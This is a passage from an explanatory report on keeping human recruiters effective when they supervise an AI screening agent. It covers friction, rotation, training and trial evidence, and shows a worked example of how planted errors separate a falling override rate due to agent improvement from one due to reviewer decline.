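| Practice | Each recruiter regularly screens some applications without the agent | Proposed to preserve skill, with no reported trial on agents |
| Training | Recruiters learn which errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue | Proposed, with no reported trial on agents |

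Friction has the most direct support. Rating an applicant first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with a judgement one has already seen. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so a provider competing for customers may be reluctant to add friction unless the law or the buyer requires it. If the recruiter had to rate all 2,000 applicants first, the agent would save almost no work, so rating first makes more sense for borderline cases and a random sample.

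Trials of other aids for people who supervise agents have been discouraging. A new interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and in Yan's experiment, showing people fewer actions did not improve their decisions. Neither trial tested rotation or regular practice, and a trial would have to run for months to show whether either preserves skill.

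An employer can still measure whether its own remedies work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, but that figure is ambiguous by itself. Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the recruiter catches. If the recruiter never overrides a correct decision, then

share overridden = *e* × *c*

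share of errors that get through = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the recruiter catches 40% of its errors. The recruiter overrides 4% of decisions, and errors remain in 6%. A year later, the recruiter overrides only 2%. This could mean that the agent has become twice as accurate, which would leave errors in 3% of cases, or that the recruiter has become half as good at catching them, which would leave errors in 8%.

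Planting known errors can distinguish the two, because it measures *c* directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate staff. A recruiter who fears a bad rating might override good decisions to look attentive, so an employer should count those wrong overrides too.
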